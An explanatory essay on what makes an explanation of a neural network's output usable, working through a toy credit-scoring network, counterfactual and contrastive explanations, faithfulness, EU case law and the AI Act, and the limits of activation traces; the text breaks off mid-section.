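# What Counts as a Human-Usable Explanation of a Neural Network's Output

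## What the network computes and what an explanation adds

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a question, into an output by multiplying and adding numbers. Engineers design the general scheme of the calculation, but an automatic process called training sets the numbers in it by repeatedly correcting them on example data. The people who built a network that sorts X-rays or writes essays may therefore be unable to explain in ordinary terms why it gave one output rather than another. Researchers who try to explain these outputs call their field explainable AI (XAI) or interpretability. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) trace the label XAI to a 2016 call for research from DARPA, the US defence research agency. They also point out that the General Data Protection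 Regulation and the AI Act, the main European laws on the matter, both leave "explanation" undefined.

Someone who has a network's files can rerun its calculation, see every step, and reproduce the output exactly. The rerun yields a list of numbers, usually a very long one, which is not what most people want when they ask why they got an output. A network with two hidden units is enough to show what they want.

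### Weights, layers and training

A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, forms a weighted sum of them, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and passes on the result. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) gives a version of this standard description for philosophers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the result, and any layers between them are called hidden layers. The network's weights are the multipliers in the weighted sums and the constants that units add. After training, the weights stay the same for every input. An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that the network computes while processing one input, so activations differ from one applicant or question to the next.

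Training usually starts from random weights. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) formally describes training using a dataset of n examples and a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on them. For each weight, the usual procedure works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds, the developers freeze the weights and put the network to use. The examples then take no part in the calculation, and what each one contributed survives only in the weights, mixed with the contributions of all the others.

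Language models need two more terms. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic output is a probability for every token that might come next. At each token position it keeps a list of numbers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The token itself supplies the starting values. Each layer then reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the list after layer ℓ is

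h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Δ_attention + Δ_feed-forward

The attention term brings in information from other token positions, while the feed-forward term works on one position at a time. Each layer adds to the numbers in the list without overwriting them, so a late layer can still use what an early one added unless a layer in between has cancelled it. After the last layer, a final set of weights converts the list into next-token probabilities. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, and in large models the list can contain tens of thousands of numbers.

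### A credit network worked by hand

Suppose a lender uses a network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output, the score. The inputs are income and debts, both in tens of thousands of euros, and years at the current address. The lender grants credit when the score is 0 or above. One applicant has an income of 2, debts of 3 and one year at her address.

| Quantity | Formula | Value for this applicant |
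|---|---|---|
| h1 | max(0, debts − income) | max(0, 3 − 2) = 1 |
| h2 | max(0, income + years − 2) | max(0, 2 + 1 − 2) = 1 |
| score | 1 − 2·h1 + 0.5·h2 | 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5 |

The function max(0, ·) turns any negative number into zero. The score falls below 0, so the network refuses credit. The values in the last column form the activation trace, the complete record of activations for this one output. By comparison, a loan officer might write, "refused because debts exceed income; with debts of 2.75 or less it would have been granted".

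Arithmetic confirms the second half. If income stays at 2, years stay at 1, and debts are some amount d above 2, then h1 is d − 2, h2 is still 1, and the score is 1 − 2(d − 2) + 0.5 = 5.5 − 2d. That is 0 or more exactly when d is at most 2.75. If debts are 2 or less, h1 is zero and the score is 1.5, so she gets the credit there too.

The first half of the sentence is less precise. This network never refuses anyone whose debts stay within their income, because h1 is then zero and the score cannot drop below 1. But at debts of 2.5 the applicant owes more than she earns, and the network grants credit with a score of 0.5. A reader who took "debts exceed income" for the whole rule would get that case wrong, but the sentence also gives the figure of 2.75, which prevents the mistake.

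It is also a selection. An income of 2.2 would have had the same effect (h1 = 0.8, h2 = 1.2, score 0), and so would a second year at the address (h2 = 2, score 0). Statements about how the output would differ if the input did are called counterfactual explanations. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, write that an algorithm usually generates them by searching for the altered input that changes the output while staying as similar as possible to the original. They add that any measure of similarity is open to dispute. Here the measure determines which explanation the applicant gets. If a euro of income counts the same as a euro of debt, and only one figure may change, the nearest alternative is 2,000 euros more income. Paying off 2,500 euros of debt comes second, though it may be the only change she can make.

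The loan officer's sentence follows entirely from the weights and the inputs, so in one sense it adds no information. But it also describes a case that did not happen, which the trace does not include, and she can use it without doing any calculations.

Erasmus and colleagues would say that a full list of the network's weights and input values is already an explanation. On a classical account in the philosophy of science, to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and particular facts, and such a list allows exactly that deduction. They apply the argument to an 18-layer network that grades breast density in mammograms. They concede that few users could follow the list, but in their view it is still an explanation even if it is too complex to understand. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) takes the opposite view, that material counts as an explanation only if it has explanatory value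 for particular people, given what they know and what they are trying to do. The disagreement over the word makes little practical difference, because on either view the refused applicant needs an account that she can follow.

### Three things "why this output?" can mean

"Why was I refused?" may be a question about the application, the calculation, or the data from which the network learned. Zhang and colleagues divide methods into three families along these lines, and argue that the families share most of their techniques. The simplest of these is to remove something and see how the output changes, which is easy to do in the toy network.

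*Which parts of the input mattered?* Setting debts to 0 raises the score from −0.5 to 1.5, setting years to 0 lowers it to −1, and setting income to 0 lowers it to −5. By this measure, income had the largest effect, in the applicant's favour, and debts were the only input that counted against her. But an applicant with no income is an odd baseline, and a different one would give different figures.

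We can find which internal steps led to the refusal by forcing one unit at a time to zero, whatever the inputs. The score becomes 1.5 with h1 at zero, which is no longer a refusal, but −1 with h2 at zero, which still is. The refusal therefore depended on h1. In this network h1 has an obvious meaning, the excess of debts over income. Units in large networks seldom have such clear meanings, so researchers look there for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each stand for one property.

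*Which training data made the network behave this way?* If training had set the weight on h1 to −1.5 instead of −2, the score would have been exactly 0 and the applicant would have received credit. Perhaps a run of defaults among indebted borrowers in the lender's old records pushed the weight below −1.5. To find out, the lender could delete one record, retrain the network and compare the scores. This method, called leave-one-out attribution, requires a full retraining for every record tested. The lender cannot get the answer from the trace, because it does not contain the old records.

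A good answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. An applicant planning to reapply next year has little use for the old records, and someone who suspects those records were biased learns nothing from the figure 2.75.

### Explanation and justification

Explaining the refusal does not show that it was right. Arguing that it was right requires a justification. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a definition in which an explanation answers "how did the system arrive at the prediction?" and a justification answers "why should we believe the prediction is correct?" A lender who replies that people this deep in debt often fail to repay is giving a justification, which could be sound even if debts played no part in the calculation. If a clerk typed 3 for debts that were really 2, the explanation of the refusal is still accurate, even though the refusal is a mistake.

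Tajouri and colleagues apply both stages to a refused loan. The lender first explains that the applicant's income is below the threshold needed to cover the instalments. The applicant may then ask who set the threshold and why, and the lender has to offer reasons that a reasonable person could accept, such as a credit policy meant to keep borrowers out of debts they cannot repay. Huang and Grote use "justification" to mean the broader case for using a model on a whole population, so it helps to check which sense a writer intends.

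*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that credit scoring should be held to a standard of legal justification instead of explanation, because the raw results of explanation methods give consumers no knowledge they can act on. The complaint about raw results seems fair, but Tajouri and colleagues themselves point out that whoever issues a justification can pick reasons the recipient will accept in place of the true ones. In their hypothetical example, a company's software rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood, and the company defends this as support for the local economy. The rejected applicants cannot test that defence without some account of what the software did with their addresses.

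### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two standards for judging an explanation of how an output came about, and an explanation can meet either one without the other. It is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a separate text generator, trained on letters by human loan officers, writes the lender's letters and sees only the application and the decision. It writes, "Your income is below the required minimum." Most applicants would believe that, but the network has no minimum income. With income and debts both at 0 and one year at the address, the score is 1 and the network grants credit. Jacovi and Goldberg give a generator trained on human explanations as a case where nothing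 guarantees faithfulness. A crude test, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes from earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues, is to replace the model's weights with random numbers. If a method still gives the same explanations, it was not explaining the model. The letter generator has no access to the weights, so it would write the same letter for the same application and refusal, whatever the weights were.

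An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model on the output, which contained no mention of cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model sometimes answered with enthusiasm for cats. "It answered that way because of training on lists of numbers" is a true explanation that would strike most people as absurd. It is also incomplete if the 2026 paper is right to tie the effect to LoRA, a form of further training that saves computation by adjusting only a small set of added weights.

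A false explanation that sounds convincing does more harm than a true one that sounds odd, because nothing about it prompts anyone to check. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but wrong explanation of that prediction. Language models already pose this danger. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found a model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer was incorrect.

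*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) gives little support for the idea that plausible explanations, the ones people find convincing, tend to be faithful. Its experiments compared methods for training classifiers to use the proper evidence instead of a shortcut, an accidental cue that goes along with the right answer. Two of the methods could raise fidelity, the degree to which an explanation captures the model's current decision process, but less consistently than they raised plausibility. A third could make the classifier more robust to changes in the shortcut while making its explanations less faithful. These were controlled tests, and other settings may differ, but they show that neither plausibility nor fidelity can be safely inferred from the other. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) warns that researchers who rely on plausibility present images chosen to look compelling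 and end up fitting their explanation methods to human intuition.

Faithfulness therefore has to be tested separately. For the credit network, arithmetic is enough to test it. For a large network, researchers have only proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a simple proxy, which tests whether an observer with the explanation predicts the model's behaviour on related inputs better than an observer without it.

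The loan officer's sentence does well on this test for this applicant, because anyone who has read it can predict the outcome at any level of debt. It does badly for someone with an income of 4, debts of 4.5 and one year at the address. "Debts exceed income" suggests a refusal, but h1 is 0.5 and h2 is 3, so the network grants credit with a score of 1.5. Jacovi and Goldberg expect failures like this from every explanation, because an approximation of the model's reasoning loses information. They ask researchers to report how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. By that standard, the sentence about 2.75 is exact for this applicant's debts but unreliable for people who earn twice as much.

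## Deciding what the explanation must let its reader do

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not define "explanation", so judges had to work out what a refused customer can ask for. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned from what the customer has to be able to do next, which is to contest the decision. The same approach is useful well beyond legal cases.

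### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her what the GDPR calls "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court. It had already told CK her score, and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it argued that anything more was a trade secret.

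A federal court ruled against the firm in October 2019. The firm sent CK nothing further, yet Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had done enough. CK sued again, and this time the Vienna administrative court had to spell out exactly what the firm owed her. It appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
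- the mathematical formula
- the value that the firm gave CK on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

So that CK could check all this, the expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court saw good reason to check, because the information the firm had sent CK implied very good credit, while the actual assessment implied she could not afford 10 euros a month.

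The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this was required by EU law. The GDPR lets people subject to a fully automated decision express their point of view and contest the decision. Nobody can do either properly without understanding the reasons, so the Court held that the main purpose of the information is to let people use those rights. It concluded that they have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result. The explanation must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form.

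Given that purpose, a firm cannot comply just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse a firm from explaining it. CK must at least be able to understand which of her personal data went into the decision. The Court's non-binding press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the firm used them.

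It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the loan officer's figure of 2.75 for the toy credit network. The Court said only that the Vienna court "could" find this sufficient, and only for profiling of this kind, so a firm cannot assume that any counterfactual will be enough. The counterfactual must also be true of the assessment the firm actually carried out. If there were two conflicting results, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference between them.

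The Court struck down an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business secret. Under the judgment, a firm that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. CK may therefore never get the formula or the year's worth of other people's scores, but the authority or court might get them and could compare them with the firm's account.

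### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds, and from when

CK's right under the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing. If a bank employee weighs a machine's score against other evidence and then refuses a loan, that right may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act is wider in this respect. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to the leasing trade body Leaseurope.

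The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure, and of the main elements of the decision. That is arguably less than the GDPR gives CK, since a bank might comply by saying how much the score counted and what else it considered, without explaining how the system calculated the score. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, so it would add little in a case like CK's.

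It is uncertain when the right starts. The AI Act, including Article 86, became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. But on 24 July the EU had published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postpones the rules for systems on the Annex III list to 2 December 2027 but does not amend Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* summarises the postponed rules as the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them, and the obligations of the companies that provide and operate them.

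The right to an explanation under Article 86 does not seem to apply yet, because the provision that makes a listed system "high-risk" does not apply until December 2027, and until then the right has little to cover. Someone refused a loan today could still argue that it applies, because Article 86 refers directly to the list, which already exists. The European Union also exempted operators of systems already in use by that date unless the design later changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private bank that leaves its present scoring system alone might therefore owe nobody an explanation under Article 86 even in 2028. Applicants refused by a machine alone have a stronger claim under the GDPR.

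### Whether the full record already explains the output

The Court of Justice ruled that a description of every step is insufficient. Erasmus and colleagues would still call such a description an explanation under the deductive account, and they argue that networks also fit three other standard accounts of scientific explanation.

A mammogram-grading network agreed with experts on 77% of test images. An inductive-statistical explanation of that success would cite the training procedure and the 41,479 training images as grounds for expecting accurate grades. A causal-mechanical explanation of a single grade would trace the signals from unit to unit. A new mechanist explanation would describe the units and layers, what each does, and how they work together to turn an image into a grade, much as a textbook explains how cells make proteins.

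Erasmus and colleagues argue that, on all four accounts, complexity harms only understanding. They reserve the word "interpretation" for the remedy, which is to turn one explanation into another that people understand better. In the toy credit network, the loan officer's sentence would be an interpretation of the table of activations.

Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI* that it is either trivial or false to say that every output has an explanation. It is trivial if "explanation" means the output's causes, known or unknown. If it means a true account that somebody could write down, Páez thinks one is not always available for deep networks.

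One objection concerns Carl Hempel's deductive account, which requires an explanation to contain general laws and rules out finite lists of particular facts. Páez says a trained network is just such a list, because its weights are particular numbers fitted to one dataset for one purpose. This objection is good against the deductive account but weaker against the mechanistic ones, which require parts and activities rather than laws.

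He also points out that the effect of changing one input in a network depends on all the other inputs, so even someone who could see every weight would struggle to relate the inputs to the output. Erasmus and colleagues could accept this entirely, because it is a point about understanding.

Páez's claim that nobody can verify which weights produced an output seems too strong. He argues that many different settings of the weights predict equally well, so an investigator cannot tell which one the model uses. That is true for an outsider like CK, who sees only results, but a developer who has the model's files can read the weights.

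Páez's most awkward point for the other side is that if explanations have to be true, surrogates do not qualify, however well people understand them. A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates a network, and researchers often use one to explain it. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the network perfectly would be the network. He would settle for "true enough". He wants the field to talk about understandable AI rather than explainable AI, and to judge understanding by how successfully a person uses the system.

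But "using the system" is an odd test for someone in CK's position, because it was the phone operator who used the system to make a decision about her. A better test of her understanding is whether she can find fault with that decision, so the test has to change with the reader.

### Why this rather than that

A reader's question also reflects what they expected. In a 2019 review of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, the computer scientist Tim Miller stressed that people seldom ask simply why something happened. They usually ask why it happened rather than something else, and the alternative they have in mind determines what counts as an answer. Philosophers call an answer to this kind of question a contrastive explanation.

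The statement CK received failed in this way. "Equal weighting" might have been true, but if the firm weighted everyone's data equally, it did so for the customers it approved too, so equal weighting cannot explain why CK was refused and they were not. She also had a more specific contrast in mind, between the very good credit standing in the firm's letter and the poor one that led to her being refused the contract. The judgment gives her a claim to an explanation of that difference.

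Questions that draw different contrasts can need different answers, even when the output and the calculation are the same. If the applicant in the toy credit network asks why the lender refused her instead of granting credit, the figure of 2.75 for her debts is an answer. If she asks why it refused her but accepted someone with debts of 4.5 and the same time at one address, her debts cannot be the reason, since they are lower. The difference is that the other applicant earns twice as much.

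The explainer often has to guess which alternative the reader has in mind. For a refusal, "rather than acceptance" is a sensible default. A language model's answer may have thousands of alternatives, and someone who asks "why did it say that?" could be surprised by the content, the tone or the fact that it answered at all. Asking the reader what they expected takes little effort and can prevent a lot of work on the wrong question.

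### The affected person, the developer and the auditor

The people who ask about a network's output also differ in what they can do about it. Most of them fall into three groups.

| Reader | Typical question | What they must be able to do | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Why this result and not the one I expected? | Contest the decision, correct an entry, or change something and reapply | The data that made the difference, and what other data would have led to |
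| Developer | Why this error and not the right output, and which part causes it? | Change the training data, the weights or the computation without breaking anything else | A cause specific enough to alter |
| Auditor | Does the system treat people lawfully, and is the company's account true? | Order a correction, impose a penalty or clear the company | Results for many people, and access to check them |

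The affected person's options call for different information. In research on actionable explainability, an explanation is useful if it helps people see what they could change to get another outcome, such as earning more before reapplying for a loan. By that standard, telling someone that the result would have been different if she were older is useless, because she cannot change her age. But if she wants to contest the decision, this may be the most valuable thing she could learn. The expert's examples of data behind CK's score included address and sex. A customer who discovered that another address would have got her the contract would have a strong objection. A firm that disclosed only the factors people can change would leave out the ones they have most reason to dispute.

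A developer can work with far more technical material, but technical detail alone does not help. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) gives "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of a finding that a developer cannot use to fix a failure. A better finding would identify a component and predict what changing it will do. For example, if a component really controls the sentiment of a review, changing it should alter the tone but not the facts or the model's performance on unrelated tasks. An explanation is worth a developer's time only if it leads to a better repair than other tools would, such as prompting and further training. In AxBench, a benchmark the paper cites, those two methods often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

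An auditor usually needs more than one case. One refusal cannot show whether a scorer disadvantages everyone in a district, but the twelve months of scores that the Vienna expert asked for might. A court acting as auditor also needs the formula, or something close to it, to check whether "equal weighting" was true, although CK would have learned very little from it.

The European Union's 2026 regulation gives auditors more power in some cases. The AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, can order operators to explain the systems it supervises, give it access to those systems, and keep the relevant data and documents. It can question staff during inspections and fine companies that supply misleading information. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation in accessible language and machine-readable form through the market surveillance authorities.

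An auditor who uses these powers to get the material may still not have an answer. Orgad and colleagues observe that regulators would like credible evidence that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, and that researchers largely cannot provide it yet, even for models whose weights are public.

### Judging interpretability by what it lets people do

Orgad and colleagues want to make this way of thinking a standard for the whole field. They think interpretability lacks a shared test of whether its methods are useful more than it lacks methods. They call research actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people would not have made without the insight.

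Interpretability research can be graded on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, from "could inform safety research" up to instructions that others can follow. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. Methods for editing a fact stored in a language model score high on both, as does a project that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Much other work scores poorly. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

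Under this proposal, researchers who write for users would have to measure whether people make better decisions with an explanation than without one. Earlier studies suggest that explanations do not reliably improve decisions. Understandability and faithfulness would count as separate criteria.

The standard may help researchers find explanations that are true as well as useful. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers fool themselves very easily, and that an objective task helps them find true insights. He adds that a true insight may still be useless, so the task should also stand in for something that matters.

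David Bau, who also studies the inner workings of networks, had already objected to Nanda's version of the idea, using the story of Venetian glassmaking (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). Orgad and colleagues describe his argument as a case for research that follows curiosity, since nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the post that started the argument, made a similar point by asking how Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their discoveries would change.

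Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't disagree. They want the whole field to use actionability as a standard, without requiring every project to be useful immediately, and they call exploratory work imperative. Their own examples support Bau's case. The methods for editing facts grew out of an earlier study of how certain layers store information. That study proposed no particular action and would have scored low on both scales.

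The reply is fair but incomplete, because criteria for judging research tend to become requirements for publishing it. If reviewers start to reject papers for low actionability, as some at the workshop may already have been inclined to do, the kind of study that made fact editing possible would be harder to publish. Orgad and colleagues do not say how reviewers should guard against that.

The objection is much weaker for explanations of one output to one person. Bau's argument is about discoveries that may become useful years later. CK wanted to contest a decision about a phone contract, and an explanation that might help someone in ten years would not have helped her. Their list of audiences includes developers, experts, end users and auditors, but not people like her, who are affected by a system that others use.

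### A checklist for a single explanation

Anyone writing or judging an explanation of one output can check four things. The order matters because a mistake about the contrast invalidates every check after it.

1. Does it answer the reader's contrast? Write down the result that the reader expected. If the explanation would be equally true of someone who got that result, it has not explained the difference. "Equal weighting" fails here.

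2. Is it faithful? Every explanation implies that some changes would alter the output and others would not. Make a few of those changes, run the network again and compare. Where the explanation holds only for some inputs, state which ones. If nobody can rerun the network, the explanation is a conjecture and its author should call it one.

3. Can this reader follow it? The author is a poor judge. Give the explanation to someone with the same background as the reader and ask what would have led to a different output. A formula may pass this test with an auditor's statistician and fail it with a phone customer. If shortening the text for the customer makes it false, cut something else.

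4. Is there enough detail to act on? Name the action first, whether that is disputing an entry, objecting to a factor, removing faulty training examples or ordering a correction, and see whether the reader could take it without writing back for more. "Your debts are too high" leaves the toy network's applicant guessing how much to repay. With "debts of 2.75 or less" she knows, and she can also notice if the lender has recorded her debts incorrectly, provided the letter states the figure it used.

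## Why a full record of activations does not explain the output

The Court of Justice recognised that a customer like CK could not use a description of every step. But an auditor with software and a few months to work might reasonably prefer the activation trace to any human-written account of it.

### The case for the trace

A trace records every step of the calculation, and anyone with the weights and the input can regenerate it and get the same output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the "straightforward explanation" and note that it is a formal proof that the network turns this input into this output, since every number follows from earlier ones by arithmetic. A correctly recorded trace cannot be plausible but false, as a lender's letter can, because it contains no claims beyond the numbers.

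Researchers who study neural networks have better data than scientists in almost any other field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare these researchers to a physicist who could see every particle and move each atom at will, but still conclude that a full record of activations is usually a poor explanation because it is not very concise or illuminating. This criticism covers several separate faults, and fixing one does not fix the others.

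### The size of the record

Llama 3 is a family of language models with publicly downloadable weights. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the version with 70 billion weights has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers at each token position. Recording the residual stream once per layer gives 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 numbers per token. For a question and answer totaling 500 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters of English, the record contains about 328 million numbers.

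A full trace is several times larger, because each layer also computes numbers that never appear directly in the residual stream. Each layer's feed-forward part has 28,672 hidden units, and its attention part has 64 heads. Each head computes a weighting for every pair of a token with itself or an earlier token, which makes 125,250 pairs for 500 tokens.

| Part of the trace | Calculation for 500 tokens | Numbers |
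|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, once per layer | 80 × 8,192 × 500 | 327,680,000 |
| Feed-forward hidden units | 80 × 28,672 × 500 | 1,146,880,000 |
| Attention weightings | 80 × 64 × 125,250 | 641,280,000 |

Someone reading one number per second, day and night, would need more than ten years for the first row alone.

A computer can read the same row almost instantly, so size would matter little if software could pick out the important numbers. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this on a machine that engineers already understand. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The simulation gives the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the processor as it started up three video games.

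When the researchers disabled transistors one at a time, 1,560 were necessary for all three games and 1,565 for none. Some of the others were necessary for only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but they help carry out simple operations such as addition, which are not specific to that game. Other transistors switched on at rates that varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct part in setting it.

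Reducing the whole record of the processor's activity to six underlying signals worked better. Some of these matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both matches were real, but it is far more useful to know, as an engineering student does, that the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result.

Jonas and Kording used conventional methods and thought that newer techniques might add some insight. Still, the processor has a short, true explanation, known to its designers, and standard software did not find it even with a complete record. The experiment also gives reason for caution about removal tests. In the toy credit network, forcing h1 to zero shows that the refusal depended on h1, but one has to look at the formula to learn that h1 measures the excess of debts over income.

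### The same decisions from different numbers

The toy network's trace has only three entries after the inputs, so nobody could complain about its length. It has another fault, which shows up if an engineer doubles the weights coming into h1 and halves the weight going out of it:

h1 = max(0, 2·debts − 2·income)

score = 1 − 1·h1 + 0.5·h2

For the refused applicant, h1 is now 2 instead of 1, and the score is 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, as before. Every other applicant's score is also unchanged, because doubling the number inside max(0, ·) doubles the result, and the halved outgoing weight cancels the change. The engineer could have used 10 or 1,000 instead of 2. The two networks make identical decisions, but a reader who compared their traces might conclude that the second treats debts more harshly.

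An activation therefore has no meaning apart from the weights around it. In the toy network, anyone who has the weights can easily see what h1 measures and in what units. This is harder in large networks, because a single hidden unit, or neuron, may respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. A reader who sees only a high value for that neuron cannot tell which of these was present.

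In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and collaborators proposed a reason for this. A network may need to represent more properties than it has neurons, and it can do so by giving each property a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. They called this superposition.

Two numbers are enough to show how it works. Suppose a network must record whether a text mentions a city, a date or a programming language, and has only two numbers in which to do it. It can use three directions, spaced evenly around a circle:

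| Properties present | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| City | 1 | 0 |
| Date | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Programming language | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| City and date | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

To check for a property, a later layer multiplies the two stored numbers by the two numbers for that property's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. If only a city is present, the check for "city" gives 1 and the other two give 0, so the network has lost nothing. If a city and a date are present, the checks for those two properties each give 0.5, which is weaker but still usable. If all three properties are present, they cancel out, and the network cannot distinguish this text from one that mentions none of them.

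The scheme works only if most properties are absent most of the time and the network can tolerate some interference. Under those conditions, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) suggests thinking of a network as a compressed version of a larger one in which every neuron stands for a single property. A person reading the trace has only the compressed version. In the table, a first number of −0.5 could mean a date or a programming language, and the reader can't tell which from that number alone.

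The evidence for superposition in real models is good but indirect. *Toy Models of Superposition* studied small artificial networks and checked the predictions against known facts about larger ones, such as that some neurons are easy to interpret and others are not. The paper treats superposition as likely to carry over to real models, but is much less certain about the geometric patterns it found. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) adds that superposition may account for only some of the neurons with several meanings. The cause hardly matters to someone reading a trace, because a neuron with several meanings is ambiguous either way. Researchers try to separate the mixed properties with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which start from the activations but produce something different from the trace.

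### What would have changed the output

The figure of 2.75 appears nowhere in the refused applicant's trace, and neither does any other fact about what would have led to credit.

With the weights, a program can supply the missing contrast by running the search behind counterfactual explanations:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the real input, x′ the altered one, f the network and d the chosen measure of distance. Applied to the applicant's debts, the search yields a sentence she can use. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that the same search on a photograph produces an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but the network confidently misclassifies.

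Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, offered two ways to distinguish them from adversarial examples. They argued that adversarial searches generally make tiny changes to many pixels, whereas a good explanation changes few things. They also argued that adversarial images could not really occur. Browne and Swift think neither reply is enough. In experiments by Su and colleagues, changing a single pixel caused a misclassification in most cases. Other researchers printed altered images and photographed them, and the networks still misclassified the photographs.

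Browne and Swift conclude that a contrast explains something only if its quantities are meaningful to the reader, such as income rather than the brightness of one pixel. This seems right for anyone asking why a photograph received its label. A developer might still find the pixel useful as evidence that the network is fragile, though that answers a different question.

The same difficulty affects contrasts inside the network. "The answer would have been different if the 4,017th number in layer 52 had been 0.3 higher" has the right grammatical form, and a program could verify it. But it would be useless to CK, and of little use to an engineer until someone knew what that number represents, or what the direction it belongs to represents. Adding contrasts to the trace therefore helps little while its numbers remain ambiguous.

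### From one input to all of them

A trace also describes only one input. The trace for debts of 3 does not contain the result for debts of 2.9, and even ten thousand traces would leave gaps between the inputs they cover. A short argument can cover far more inputs. One sentence was enough to show that the network never refuses anyone whose debts stay within their income, though writing it required knowing what makes h1 zero.

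*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned this observation into a measurement, using the length of a proof of how well a network performs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, the procedure it follows. Gross and colleagues reasoned that someone who understands the procedure should need a shorter proof.

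They trained 151 small language models to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

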